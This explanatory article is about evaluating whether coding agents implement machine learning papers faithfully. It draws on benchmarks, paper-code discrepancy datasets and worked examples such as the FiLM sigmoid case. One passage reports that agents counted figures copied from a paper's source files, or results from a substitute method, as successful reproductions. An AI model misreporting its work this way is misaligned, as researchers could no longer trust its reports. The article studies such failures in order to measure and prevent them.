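# Measuring whether coding agents implement published machine learning methods faithfully

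## What is the difference between code that runs and code that implements the paper?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, writing code, running commands and using the output to choose its next step, until it finishes the task or stops. Researchers now give these agents a published machine learning paper and ask them to implement its method. The resulting program is a faithful implementation if it follows the method as the paper specifies it and makes any reasonable choice where the paper leaves a detail unspecified. An agent can also produce runnable-but-wrong code, which executes without error, trains a model and prints believable accuracy figures but computes something other than the paper's method. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for turning papers into code, lists typical forms of this, such as a generic training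 loop in place of the paper's own algorithm or an unannounced change to a loss term.

### Papers, repositories and agents

A method paper proposes a procedure for building or training a model and reports experiments with it. For example, *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) introduced feature-wise linear modulation, a technique for answering questions about images. Its core is one short equation that scales and shifts each feature map in the network that processes the image. (A feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly the network responds to some pattern at each place in the image.) Another network processes the question and outputs two numbers for each feature map, one to scale it and one to shift it.

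An implementer needs much more than the equation. Perez and colleagues also give the architecture, with 4,096 hidden units in the question network and four blocks of 128 feature maps in the image network. Their training settings are the Adam optimiser (a standard rule for updating a network's weights), a learning rate of 0.0003, 64 examples per batch and at most 80 passes over the data. They name the dataset, CLEVR, a synthetic set of about 700,000 questions on rendered 3D shapes, and the evaluation metric, the share of questions the model answers correctly. A method paper usually also defines a loss, the quantity that training reduces. A mistake in any of these parts can leave the others working normally.

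A code repository is a folder that holds a project's programs, usually with a history of every change. For a machine learning paper, it typically contains the model definition, scripts that prepare data and run training and evaluation, configuration files, and a readme. It tends to be longer than the paper. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) presents a dataset of conflicts between papers and their code, in which the median paper has 14,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the median codebase has 39,272. Some of the extra length is supporting code. But a program needs a value for every setting, so whoever writes the code ends up deciding things that the paper never mentions.

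Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, are two widely used coding agents. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) ask agents to inspect a paper's source files, write an implementation, run the experiments, compare the outputs with the paper's claims and prepare a report. The model works inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that includes its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Hans and Bilionis report that with little more than a bare prompt, the agent often stopped after part of the paper or lost track of which claim came next. It could also count figures copied from the paper's source files, or results from a substitute method, as successes. They addressed these problems with a more extensive scaffold that keeps records in files and runs checks outside the agent before a result can count as reproduced.

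Part of the trouble is that the agent relies on error messages to correct its code. If it misspells a variable name or multiplies two arrays of incompatible shape, it gets an error message and can fix the mistake. If it uses the wrong equation but the arrays have the right shapes, it gets no message. Error messages therefore help the agent get the code running, but it needs other guidance to make the code match the paper.

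### The FiLM example

Baumgärtner and Gurevych open with a case where exactly this kind of silent error occurs. A later paper borrows FiLM in order to feed the weights of its loss function into an image network. In its notation, a feature $f$ becomes

$$f' = \sigma f + \mu$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale and $\mu$ the shift, and the text puts no limit on either. The code in the matching repository first passes both numbers through a sigmoid, the function $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. So the code actually computes

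$$f' = s(\sigma)\, f + s(\mu).$$

If $f = 3$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\mu = -1$, the paper's formula gives a new feature of $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$. In the code, $s(2)$ is about 0.881 and $s(-1)$ about 0.269, so the new feature is $0.881 \times 3 + 0.269$, or about 2.91. The next layer accepts either value, so training runs without crashing in both cases.

Training can't correct this within this layer by learning larger values of $\sigma$ and $\mu$. With $f = 3$, the code's output always lies between 0 and 4, so no choice of $\sigma$ and $\mu$ produces 5. The scale can shrink a feature but can't enlarge it or flip its sign, and the shift can only increase it. Unconstrained FiLM layers often enlarge features, flip their signs and shift them downwards. In the image-question model of Perez and colleagues, the learned scales ranged from −15 to 19, and 36% of the scales and 76% of the shifts were negative.

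However, the rest of the network can make up for much of the loss, which makes the error hard to notice. Perez and colleagues happened to test a similar but milder change, in which they put only the scale through a sigmoid and retrained. Accuracy on CLEVR's validation questions was 95.9%, against 97.4% for the unrestricted model, whose score had a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five runs. The gap is visible when the two scores are compared, but someone who saw only the 95.9% would have little reason to suspect an error, because the best earlier method without extra supervision had scored 95.5%.

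People wrote the code in this example without a coding agent. The example is one of the dataset's 92 real cases, which Baumgärtner and Gurevych drew from GitHub complaints and published reproduction attempts. In each case, the method in the code conflicts meaningfully with the one described in the paper. Some of the repositories are reimplementations by people other than the paper's authors.

Other real cases in the dataset affect other parts of the pipeline, and their code also runs without errors. One paper adds a penalty of $\xi^2$ to its loss when the quantity $\xi$ is negative. The code reverses the sign, so it gives a penalty of 0 instead of 4 at $\xi = -2$, and 4 instead of 0 at $\xi = 2$. Another paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the fraction of its sampled answers that are correct. The code takes the maximum instead of the mean, so one correct answer in ten gives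 a confidence of 1 instead of 0.1.

### Four claims about the same code

When someone reports that an agent's implementation of a paper "works", they could mean any of four things:

1. The code runs: it executes to the end without an error.
2. The code implements the method: its operations are the ones that the paper specifies.
3. The code reproduces the reported results: its numbers or trends come out close to those in the paper.
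4. The paper's conclusion is true.

The code in the sigmoid case runs but doesn't implement the paper. A correct implementation can also fail to run, for example when a missing software package stops it before training starts. Hu and colleagues built their system to check the two separately. One set of checks installs the dependencies, imports the modules and launches the scripts. A separate review, meant to catch code that runs but departs from the paper, checks whether the code meets each requirement extracted from the paper.

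A faithful implementation can also miss the published number. Hans and Bilionis point out that data sampling, random initialisation and hyperparameters (settings that a person fixes before training) can change a result even when the description of the algorithm stays the same. Unfaithful code can match the number by copying it or by using a different method that performs about as well. Baumgärtner and Gurevych likewise note that generated repositories may run perfectly and score highly with a method fundamentally unlike the one in the paper. If the code that produced a paper's numbers included an undocumented sigmoid, the implementer who follows the text most carefully is the most likely to get different numbers.

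The fourth claim is an interpretation of the results. Perez and colleagues concluded that FiLM's success is not closely linked to normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values to make training easier. Their evidence was that the FiLM layer could be placed somewhere other than directly after a normalisation step with little loss of accuracy. Three of the four alternative positions they tried scored between 96.6% and 97.7%, and the other scored 95.0%. Removing normalisation entirely lowered accuracy to 93.7%, which they attributed to its general usefulness in training rather than a special link with FiLM. Another team could reproduce all these numbers with flawless code and still dispute that interpretation, or doubt that it holds beyond CLEVR. Checks on an agent's implementation bear directly on the first three claims, but only indirectly on the fourth, because results from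 an incorrect implementation are poor evidence about the method.

### Rerunning the authors' code and rebuilding the method

One way to obtain a paper's results again is to rerun the authors' code on their data. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces this ideal to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout at Stanford, who from at least 1990 required his students to leave their theses in a state that let a colleague regenerate the analysis and figures with a single command. A quite different way is to rebuild the method from the paper's text by writing new code.

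An agent that reruns a repository has to install old software, find the right script and read off the right output. That can be fiddly, but the code already contains the method, including any sigmoid that the paper leaves out. A successful rerun therefore supports the first and third claims but gives almost no evidence on the second. Rebuilding the method from the paper is harder, and it tests the paper's description. Hans and Bilionis note that the paper's materials may omit the sampled training data, the random seeds, the preprocessing conventions or the state of the optimiser. They barred their agents from using author code, so each agent had to infer the method from those materials. Agent benchmarks differ in the same way. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun supplied code on supplied data, while in PaperBench, from OpenAI, they build a codebase from the paper and run its experiments.

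Rebuilding software has a weakness as a check. Barba recounts that in 2009 the statistician David Donoho and his colleagues rejected the idea that reproducibility should mean rewriting the software from scratch. If the new results don't match the originals, the mistake could be in either program, and the only way to find it is to compare their code and data in detail. The same problem applies to agents, so most ways of measuring faithfulness need a trusted account of what the correct code should do, whether that is another program or a detailed list of requirements.

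Publications disagree about what "reproduce" and "replicate" mean. Barba sorted several dozen of them and found that some use the words interchangeably, while the rest split into two groups with opposite definitions. In the larger group, to reproduce is to get the same results from the original data and code, and to replicate is to reach the same findings with new data. The smaller group swaps these meanings, and the earliest direct swap that Barba could find was in a 2009 machine learning workshop paper. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, adopted the swapped definitions in 2016 and later switched to the larger group's definitions. *Reproducible Workflow* (Prabhu and Fox, 2020) lists the association's 2020 definitions alongside Claerbout's.

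Writing new code from a paper and running it on the paper's own dataset doesn't fit "replication" or "reproduction" well as the larger camp uses them, because the code is new but the data are not. Writers on coding agents use both words. Hans and Bilionis call the task replication, while Hu and colleagues call much the same task reproduction. "Rerun" and "rebuild" are plainer. When a benchmark's name uses either of the other two words, readers may need to look up what the agent was given to start from.

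### Three ways of checking

Researchers check a rebuilt method in three main ways. They can test it by running the agent's code and a reference implementation (trusted code, usually adapted from the authors' own) on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. In the FiLM example, the agent's code would return 2.91 and the reference would return 5. They can also use result matching, which compares the finished program's numbers or trends with those in the paper. This would reveal the sigmoid only if it changed the final accuracy by more than the checker would attribute to chance. Finally, an expert or a language model can read the code against a rubric, a weighted list of requirements drawn from the paper. An entry such as "the scale and shift are unconstrained" would expose the error if the rubric's writer had thought to include it.

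## What counts as faithful when the paper leaves details out?

A paper is underspecified when it omits details that an implementer must then decide. Such gaps cause trouble for people as well as agents. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, cites Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 papers without their authors' code, which succeeded for 162 of them. It also cites studies that attribute such failures to missing code, missing data and experiments described in too little detail. When a paper leaves gaps, a checker must decide what the agent's code should match before judging whether it does.

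### The text, the code and the intent

A checker can compare an agent's code with the paper's text, with the authors' own code, or with what the authors intended.

An implementation is faithful if it is consistent with the paper's text, so more than one program can be faithful when the text leaves details out. The implementer's choices for those details must still be reasonable. If a paper omits the batch size, 32 and 64 may both be fine, but 1 isn't if the method compares the examples in a batch with one another. When authors write that they follow an earlier paper's setup, the details of that setup apply wherever they don't announce a change.

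The authors' code is a single program with a value for every setting, which makes it much easier to test against. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce social-science results from a paper's text and data, found that many mismatches came from variable codings, data filters or estimation procedures that the papers omitted or left ambiguous. It argues that code is already the "source of truth" for reproducing results, so authors should align their narrative with the code instead of trying to put every detail into prose. Treating the code as the standard is sensible for recovering the published numbers, but it can't settle whether the code carries out the published method, because it makes the code correct by definition.

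The authors' intent is the version they would say they meant if asked. Evaluators can use it to correct a typo in an equation or a slip in the code. But someone has to ask the authors, who may no longer remember why a particular line is there.

An equivalence test runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so here it measures agreement with the authors' code. If that code is one of several implementations the paper's text permits, the test wrongly fails any faithful program that handles the unspecified details differently. The problem is worse if the code contradicts the text, because every faithful program then fails on inputs that expose the conflict, and an agent can pass only by departing from the paper.

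### An example with L1 and L2 normalisation

Many methods rescale a list of numbers, or vector, to a standard size. L1 normalisation divides each entry by the sum of the absolute values, and L2 normalisation divides it by the vector's ordinary geometric length:

$$x_{\text{L1}} = \frac{x}{\sum_i |x_i|}, \qquad x_{\text{L2}} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

L1 normalisation divides the vector (3, 4) by its sum, 7, which gives about (0.43, 0.57). L2 normalisation divides it by its length, 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8).

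Suppose a paper's authors write only that they "normalise the features", and their code uses L1 normalisation. An agent could reasonably choose either L1 or L2, and both implementations would be faithful. But a test against the authors' code passes only the L1 version, so the result depends on whether the agent happened to make the same choice as the authors.

Suppose a paper specifies L2 but its code uses L1. A test based on the code fails an agent that follows the text and passes one that misreads the paper or uses L1 out of habit. The results are the same whether the authors switched to L1 late in the project and forgot to update the paper, or intended L2 and somebody typed the wrong argument in the code.

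Whether the choice between L1 and L2 normalisation matters depends on what the program does with the vectors afterwards. If it compares only their directions, as cosine similarity does, both give identical results. If it ranks items by their dot product with a query (multiply matching entries and add them up), the order can change. With the query (3, 2), the items (3, 4) and (5, 0) score about 2.43 and 3 after L1 normalisation, but 3.4 and 3 after L2, so the top result switches from (5, 0) to (3, 4). A test of the normalising function alone fails the agent in both cases, even though the choice doesn't affect the cosine similarity results.

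### How papers and their code conflict

Mismatches of this kind occur in published research code, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych use L1 versus L2 as their example when they define them. In SciCoQA, their dataset that includes the sigmoid case, they define a paper-code discrepancy as a "semantic conflict" between the published method and its implementation. A discrepancy counts as meaningful only if it fundamentally changes the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. They sort the discrepancies into three types.

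| Type | Meaning | Real cases | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | The code implements logic distinct from the paper's description | 51 | A loss penalises positive values where the paper penalises negative ones |
| Paper omission | The code includes an important component that the paper doesn't mention | 29 | A graph network applies batch normalisation, which the paper never mentions |
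| Code omission | The code lacks a step that the paper describes | 12 | A classifier trains on generated images alone, where the paper combines them with the originals |

An agent working from the text would probably fail a test against the authors' code in all three examples. In the batch normalisation case, it would fail without contradicting anything in the paper. But that paper follows the setup of an earlier one, so an implementer would have to check the earlier paper before concluding that the choice is open.

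Telling a difference from a paper omission often takes judgement, because a formula without an extra step may rule that step out or merely leave it unmentioned. Baumgärtner and Gurevych class the sigmoid case as a paper omission because the paper never mentions a sigmoid. But according to one of the dataset's two descriptions of the case, the paper elsewhere computes the scale and shift explicitly with affine maps (a weighted sum plus a constant), and an affine map can't include a sigmoid. On that reading, the paper rules out the sigmoid, and an agent that added one would be unfaithful.

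A separate label records which part of the research pipeline the conflict affects. There are six categories:

- algorithm, meaning the order of steps, the operations or the core logic;
- model, meaning the architecture or the initial weights;
- loss, meaning the definition of the loss or its terms;
- evaluation, meaning the metrics and the scripts that compute them;
- data, meaning the choice, preprocessing, augmentation or filtering of datasets;
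- training, meaning the learning process, schedule or optimisation.

Algorithm and loss are the largest categories of conflict in the real cases, at 25% and 24%. These parts of a program usually contain a paper's contribution, so the conflicts extend beyond peripheral settings.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude bugs unrelated to the paper's description, as well as default settings that differ from the paper's if a user can restore the paper's values through a configuration file or command-line option. They also exclude trivial engineering details that papers normally omit, such as a small number added to a denominator to keep a calculation stable. Bugs that contradict the paper's description still count. The reversed penalty in the table looks like an ordinary coding mistake, but it is included because it contradicts a stated formula. In another included case, each worker in a distributed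 training scheme should make several updates and add up the gradients, but the code stops after one batch and the lines that would do the adding are commented out.

A missing detail can be scientifically trivial and still decide whether code passes a test. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests individual functions against the authors' code, lists techniques for numerical stability among the information that papers leave out. Such a technique could matter in L2 normalisation, for example. The vector (0, 0) has length 0, so the plain formula divides zero by zero and returns an invalid number. With a tiny constant added to the denominator, it returns (0, 0). Each task in the benchmark has ten test cases, and the code must pass all of them, so one such input would fail an implementation that a human reader would call correct.

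### Authors' code as ground truth

Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched GitHub for repositories from 2020 to 2025 that linked to a research paper and had at least one issue (a public report of a problem or question). They found 1,890 repositories with 10,636 issues. A small language model flagged 232 issues as possible discrepancies, and the researchers read these and accepted 59. They also collected 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a single paper with open-source code, mostly from the ML Reproducibility Challenge and the reproducibility tracks of two information retrieval conferences. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible discrepancies from these reports, and the researchers kept 65.

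They then had GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check each of the 124 remaining cases against the paper and the code, and settled disagreements by hand. The final 92 cases span 72 papers, with 42 cases from GitHub and 50 from reproduction reports.

Half of the cases from reproduction reports are paper omissions, compared with 4 of the 42 from GitHub. This may be because a GitHub user typically notices a line that contradicts a formula, while someone reproducing a whole paper also has reason to notice extra components. Whatever the reason, the mix of types depends heavily on who looked for the discrepancies, so the dataset's proportions aren't reliable estimates for research code in general.

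The 92 cases also don't show how common discrepancies are, because the search began with complaints and reproduction attempts. But a paper with one known discrepancy may have others. For 20 of the papers, the researchers checked by hand the additional discrepancies that three language models had reported. Combined with the cases already on record, and excluding minor ones, this produced 129 distinct discrepancies, or more than six per paper. All 20 papers were already known to have at least one discrepancy, so the average for a random paper could be much lower. The count could also be incomplete, since it includes only what the three models or earlier readers noticed.

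Whether the paper or the code is the better guide depends partly on why they differ. Baumgärtner and Gurevych mention papers whose writer didn't write the code, simplifications for readability, and late code changes that never reached the manuscript. After a late change, the code may represent the method that the researchers used and believe in. After a simplification, the paper and code may express the same intent at different levels of detail. If the difference comes from a coding slip, the paper is the better guide. Anyone who uses a repository as the reference implementation first has to compare it with the paper, decide what caused each conflict, and either correct the reference or tell the agent about the conflict. Otherwise the test rewards agents for repeating undocumented choices and mistakes.

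### Three ways to deal with the gaps

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses clarifications from each paper's original authors. It covers 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and bars agents from the authors' repositories. Each paper comes with an addendum that contains the clarifications and identifies parts of the paper that the agent can ignore. The clarifications grew out of the work on the grading rubrics. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then answered questions about ambiguous methods or results, often over several rounds of feedback.

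This approach moves the standard towards the authors' intent and protects agents from arbitrary penalties. One rubric entry requires a network to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling them to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. An agent could reasonably bin the rewards differently, so the entry is fair only if the paper or the addendum gives the procedure. Some papers also have an addendum that only the grader sees, with reference information to make the marking more accurate. If it contained a choice that the agent had no way of knowing, the agent would again face arbitrary penalties.

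Starace and colleagues also had reason not to use the original code as a standard, because they found that it is often incomplete or buggy and wouldn't be expected to earn a perfect score. They acknowledge that the rubrics involve choices too, since the papers' authors helped decide what mattered and how much weight to give it, and that many other rubrics for the same papers would have been equally valid.

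The selection of papers removed some of the difficulty before anyone wrote an addendum. One filter required a paper to include enough detail to replicate its results from scratch. GPT-4o applied this and the other filters first, and people then read a random sample of the papers that passed to catch problems it had missed. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to collaborate. The benchmark therefore covers fairly complete papers whose authors were willing to explain missing details.

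Xiang and colleagues kept the authors' code as the standard and recorded where the paper falls short of it. Their benchmark has 100 tasks from 36 natural language processing papers published in 2024. In each task, the model writes one function to fit into the existing repository, with access to the paper, its cited literature and the surrounding code. The annotators compared every reference function with its description and noted whatever was missing or mismatched. They sorted the missing information into four groups:

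- hyperparameters and configurations, such as thresholds, batch sizes or the use of an L1 or L2 penalty on the weights;
- numerical stability techniques, such as the treatment of division by zero;
- implementation logic, such as how to split the data or where to apply dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training);
- coding strategy, such as caching or the rule for stopping early.

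Three models then received these notes as extra input. The measure is execution accuracy, the share of tasks on which the code passes every test case.

| Model | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini (low reasoning effort) | 0.18 | 0.22 |

With 100 tasks, a score near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gains for GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini could be chance. DeepSeek-V3's gain of 25 tasks is too large to be chance. At least for this model, many apparent failures came from not knowing what the authors had done. It still failed 53 tasks with the notes, so missing information doesn't explain all of its failures. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a newer model might guess more of the conventions unaided or make better use of the notes.

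DeepSeek-V3 could already look for the missing details, because Xiang and colleagues' scaffold includes a component that searches the paper and the works it cites. Adding this component to the one that handles code raised the model's score from 0.21 to 0.22. Either the details weren't in those documents or the model didn't find them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that hyperparameters can generally be recovered from the paper, related literature or the repository, while the other three groups require familiarity with the usual conventions of machine learning code.

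Where the paper and the code conflict, the notes give the agent the code's version. An agent that follows them departs from the paper in order to pass, which raises its score but makes its program less faithful. Mismatches were far rarer than omissions in the benchmark, so they probably account for little of the gain. Even with complete notes, some valid programs could fail. Xiang and colleagues point out that a standard loss function written by hand can produce slightly different outputs from the same function in a software library.

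Hu and colleagues built ReproAgent to fill in details missing from papers without help from authors or annotators. They describe a method's specification as split between requirements explicit in the paper and those implicit in software defaults, community conventions or the code of cited work. For example, a paper may cite an earlier method without repeating its update rule, or mention a benchmark's "standard" data augmentation that is written out only in a repository.

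ReproAgent separates the requirements a paper states from the details it leaves implicit. It links each requirement to its source passage and searches related repositories for code that could supply the implicit details. For each piece of code it borrows, it records which requirement the code supports and why it was a match. When it generates a file, it also lists the choices it inferred because its instructions didn't specify them. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the code-only version of PaperBench, removing the related repositories lowered the average score more than removing the list of requirements. Some of that loss came from file layout and experiment wiring, so it doesn't measure only how well borrowed code settles scientific details.

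One of their examples concerns a penalty that discourages a network from forgetting what it learned earlier:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta_i$ is a current weight, $\theta^*_i$ is its value before the new training began, $F_i$ measures how important that weight was, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The record for this requirement contains the formula, quoted from the paper, and an instruction for the agent to use $\lambda = 10{,}000$ by default. The quoted passages don't contain that number, but the record also cites the source paragraphs, so a reviewer can check where it came from.

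A choice based on borrowed code may be reasonable but differ from what the authors did. In the sigmoid case, an agent that looked up the original FiLM method would write the unconstrained version, which matches the text but fails a test against the repository. *PaperCompiler* (2026) describes a related system that keeps uncertain details explicit instead of silently resolving them, and assigns each requirement to the part of the repository that must implement it. Its reported gains are largest in comparisons with author implementations. That is encouraging, but the doubts above about using the authors' code as a standard also apply here.

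### Does supplying clarifications make the task fairer or easier?

An addendum that supplies details missing from a paper makes the score fairer, because an agent doesn't lose marks for a reasonable choice that differs from the authors'. It also keeps comparisons with people fair, since the human participants in PaperBench received the same addenda as the agents. But a benchmark that supplies these details doesn't test whether an agent can notice that one is missing, look for it, and choose something sensible if the search fails. An agent given a new paper at work usually has to do all this, because there is no addendum.

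*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that noticing a gap in a method's description is harder than clarifying it. It studies whether a description contains enough information for a competent implementer or coding agent to build the intended method without unsupported assumptions. Its benchmark includes 163 real gaps from reproducibility reports and GitHub issues. When 13 language models saw only the description and had to locate what was wrong with it, the best score on the real cases was 9.6%. When the models were told what the gap was and had to propose a way of clarifying it, the best score was 80.6%. The two tasks have different scoring rules, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. An addendum spares the agent from having to find the gaps itself, which is the step at which the models did worst.

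The results from *RECLAIM* match this pattern less clearly. Its strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers whose code, data and trained weights were all available, and 12% of papers without code. Missing details probably contributed to the gap, but an agent without code also has much more to write and run, and the two groups contain different papers. Xiang and colleagues isolated the effect of missing information much better by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without clarifications.

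A score obtained with clarifications is therefore best read as measuring how well an agent implements a method once someone has settled the open questions. It probably overstates how well the agent would do without that help. Asking agents to list their assumptions, as ReproAgent does, would let a reviewer tell a reasonable choice from a misreading. But Ma and colleagues' results suggest that these lists will be incomplete, because an agent that doesn't notice a gap will fill it without recording that it made a choice.

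## How can running the code test whether a method was implemented correctly?

An equivalence test can catch a wrong choice even if the agent didn't notice it was making one. The test compares only outputs, so nobody has to read the agent's code, but the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. SciReplicate-Bench, the benchmark in which Xiang and colleagues tried out their clarifying notes, is a good example of how to build such tests from published papers.

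### Building the test

The annotators began with method papers from the main natural language processing conferences of 2024 whose authors had released code. They dropped repositories with fewer than five stars on GitHub. They also dropped papers that needed too much computing power, had badly structured code or had drawn complaints about reproduction. For each remaining paper they installed the repository and tried to replicate its experiments, and they excluded it if they couldn't fix the errors. They then built each task as follows:

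1. They matched a passage of the paper to the code that carries it out, and rewrote that code as a single standalone function. If the code was too scattered to rewrite in this way, they excluded the paper.
2. They removed randomness by fixing the seeds of random number generators and replacing operations whose results can vary between runs, such as looping over an unordered set.
3. They drew ten test cases from the datasets that the repository already used, and wrote a script for that task to compare an agent's outputs with the reference outputs.
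4. They gave the model the function's signature (its name, with a description of each input and output), the LaTeX source of the passage, the whole paper with its cited works, and the rest of the repository.
5. They inserted the model's function into the repository and ran it. The task counts towards execution accuracy only if all ten outputs match.

Isolating one function makes a failure easier to interpret. The data loading, training loop and evaluation come from the paper's original code, so a wrong output points to the new function. But the task is narrower than implementing a whole paper, because the agent doesn't have to organise a project and the surrounding code contains hints about what the missing function should do. The selection rules also favour papers with tidy code and self-contained algorithms, so the scores may overstate how well the same models would do on an average paper.

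### Averaging or summing a loss

Suppose a paper defines its training loss as the average loss over the $B$ examples in a batch:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell_i.$$

If four examples have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the reference implementation returns their mean, 3. If an agent's code doesn't divide by $B$, it returns 12 and fails the test.

The final accuracy might not reveal this mistake. Under plain gradient descent, the sum makes every update four times as large. But the Adam optimiser divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels most of the difference, so the trained model could be about as good as the correct one. The mistake matters more if the method adds a penalty to the loss, because the penalty has only a quarter of its intended weight.

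The test catches the mistake only if its inputs expose it. With a batch of one example whose loss is 6, the average and the sum are both 6, so the faulty function passes, however many such batches the test uses. Other mistakes need other inputs. A function that takes the median instead of the average fails on the original batch, where it returns 2.5, but passes on losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where both are 2.5. In language processing, programs often pad short texts with filler and then leave the filler out of the loss. If the loss of 6 came from filler, the right answer would be the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. A test without padding would not check whether the function leaves out the filler.

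Xiang and colleagues drew test cases from each paper's own datasets, which makes the inputs realistic but doesn't guarantee that they include rare situations. If one input in ten would expose a mistake, ten independently chosen cases will still miss it about 35% of the time, and three cases will miss it about 73% of the time.

A test must also allow for rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when a program adds from the left and 0.6 when it adds the last two numbers first. A checker therefore usually accepts any output within a small tolerance of the reference. Correct code can fail because of rounding if the tolerance is too strict, and wrong code can pass if it is too loose. For example, a tolerance of 0.5 would accept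 a median of 2.5 when the correct value is 3. The right tolerance also depends on the size of the outputs. Late in training, the average loss might be 0.001 and the sum 0.004, and a fixed tolerance of 0.01 would accept one in place of the other.

Randomness is harder to allow for. Suppose the method computes its loss on two examples chosen at random from the batch. One correct run might pick 1 and 2 and return 1.5, while another picks 3 and 6 and returns 4.5. Fixing the seed makes each program repeatable, but two correct programs can still disagree if they draw their random numbers in a different order. Replacing the random choice with a fixed one removes this disagreement, but then the test no longer checks the random step, so an agent that sampled from the wrong distribution would pass. To test that step, a researcher could run both programs many times and compare the distributions of their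 outputs, which takes far more computing.

Finally, correct code can fail, as in the L1 and L2 example. If the paper says only that training minimises "the loss over the batch", summing the loss is a permitted choice, but it fails the test just as the forgotten division does. A good signature prevents some of these failures, for example by describing the output as "the mean loss over the batch". The written descriptions of inputs and outputs in SciReplicate-Bench are therefore part of the specification, and a task's fairness depends on how complete they are.

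### Scores on SciReplicate-Bench

Xiang and colleagues tested six models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. Without a scaffold, a model received only the LaTeX passage and the function signature. The full scaffold had two components. One searched the paper and the works it cited, and the other searched the repository and the web and ran the code to check for errors.

| Model | Execution accuracy, no scaffold | Execution accuracy, full scaffold | Reasoning-graph accuracy, no scaffold | Reasoning-graph accuracy, full scaffold |
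|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.070 | 0.390 | 0.739 | 0.794 |
| GPT-4o | 0.040 | 0.270 | 0.727 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.070 | 0.250 | 0.686 | 0.758 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.747 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.030 | 0.220 | 0.747 | 0.778 |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.767 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.030 | 0.170 | 0.708 | 0.768 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0.070 | 0.160 | 0.723 | 0.810 |

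Most of the gain in execution accuracy came from the component that handles code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.320 with that component alone and 0.050 with only the component that reads papers. The reference functions often call helper functions from other files in the repository. Claude used 9% of these helpers without the scaffold and 64% with it. Its score of 0.070 without the scaffold is therefore weak evidence of how well it understood the papers, because it had not been shown the code that its functions had to work with.

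Xiang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models gain less from the scaffold because they "overthink", deliberating internally instead of looking things up. The non-reasoning models opened repository files about 210 times each over the benchmark, compared with 25 times for o3-mini. But o3-mini was the only reasoning model in the study, so the result may be specific to it. Its scores at the three effort levels are also so close that, with 100 tasks, their order could be due to chance.

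All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores reflect that period. Xiang and colleagues chose papers from 2024 to reduce the chance that a model had seen their code during training. Models trained since then could well have seen it, so a high score from one of them would be harder to interpret. Models could also find the authors' code through the scaffold's web search, although they rarely used the search.

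### Does reasoning-graph accuracy measure understanding?

Reasoning-graph accuracy is meant to measure whether a model understood the algorithm, separately from whether its code works. The model must divide its function into blocks and write a comment above each one explaining which step of the paper it carries out. Each commented block becomes a node in a graph. An edge runs from an earlier block to a later one if the later block uses a variable that the earlier block defined or last changed. The annotators made the same kind of graph for the reference implementation.

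GPT-4o then matches the comments in the two graphs. An edge in the reference graph counts as matched if both of its nodes have matches and a search of the generated graph finds a corresponding connection. The score adds up the weights of everything matched:

$$S_r = \sum_{n_i \in N_m} s^n_i + \sum_{e_j \in E_m} s^e_j.$$

Here $N_m$ and $E_m$ are the matched nodes and edges. A node's weight $s^n_i$ depends on how complex its code is, measured by things like the number of function calls and arithmetic operations. An edge's weight $s^e_j$ is the product of the weights of its two nodes, and both kinds of weight are normalised.

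Xiang and colleagues are too generous in taking the high scores as evidence that the models comprehend the algorithms and struggle mainly with writing the code. The models' prompt included the algorithm's description and instructions to base their comments on it and leave out implementation details. GPT-4o matched the comments without seeing the code below them. A model could therefore match many nodes by paraphrasing the paper.

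In the loss example, one block computes the four losses and the next combines them. If the agent sums the losses in the second block but writes the comment "combine the losses over the batch", both nodes can match. The edge also matches, because the second block uses the output of the first. The function can therefore get full marks for reasoning even though it returns 12 instead of 3.

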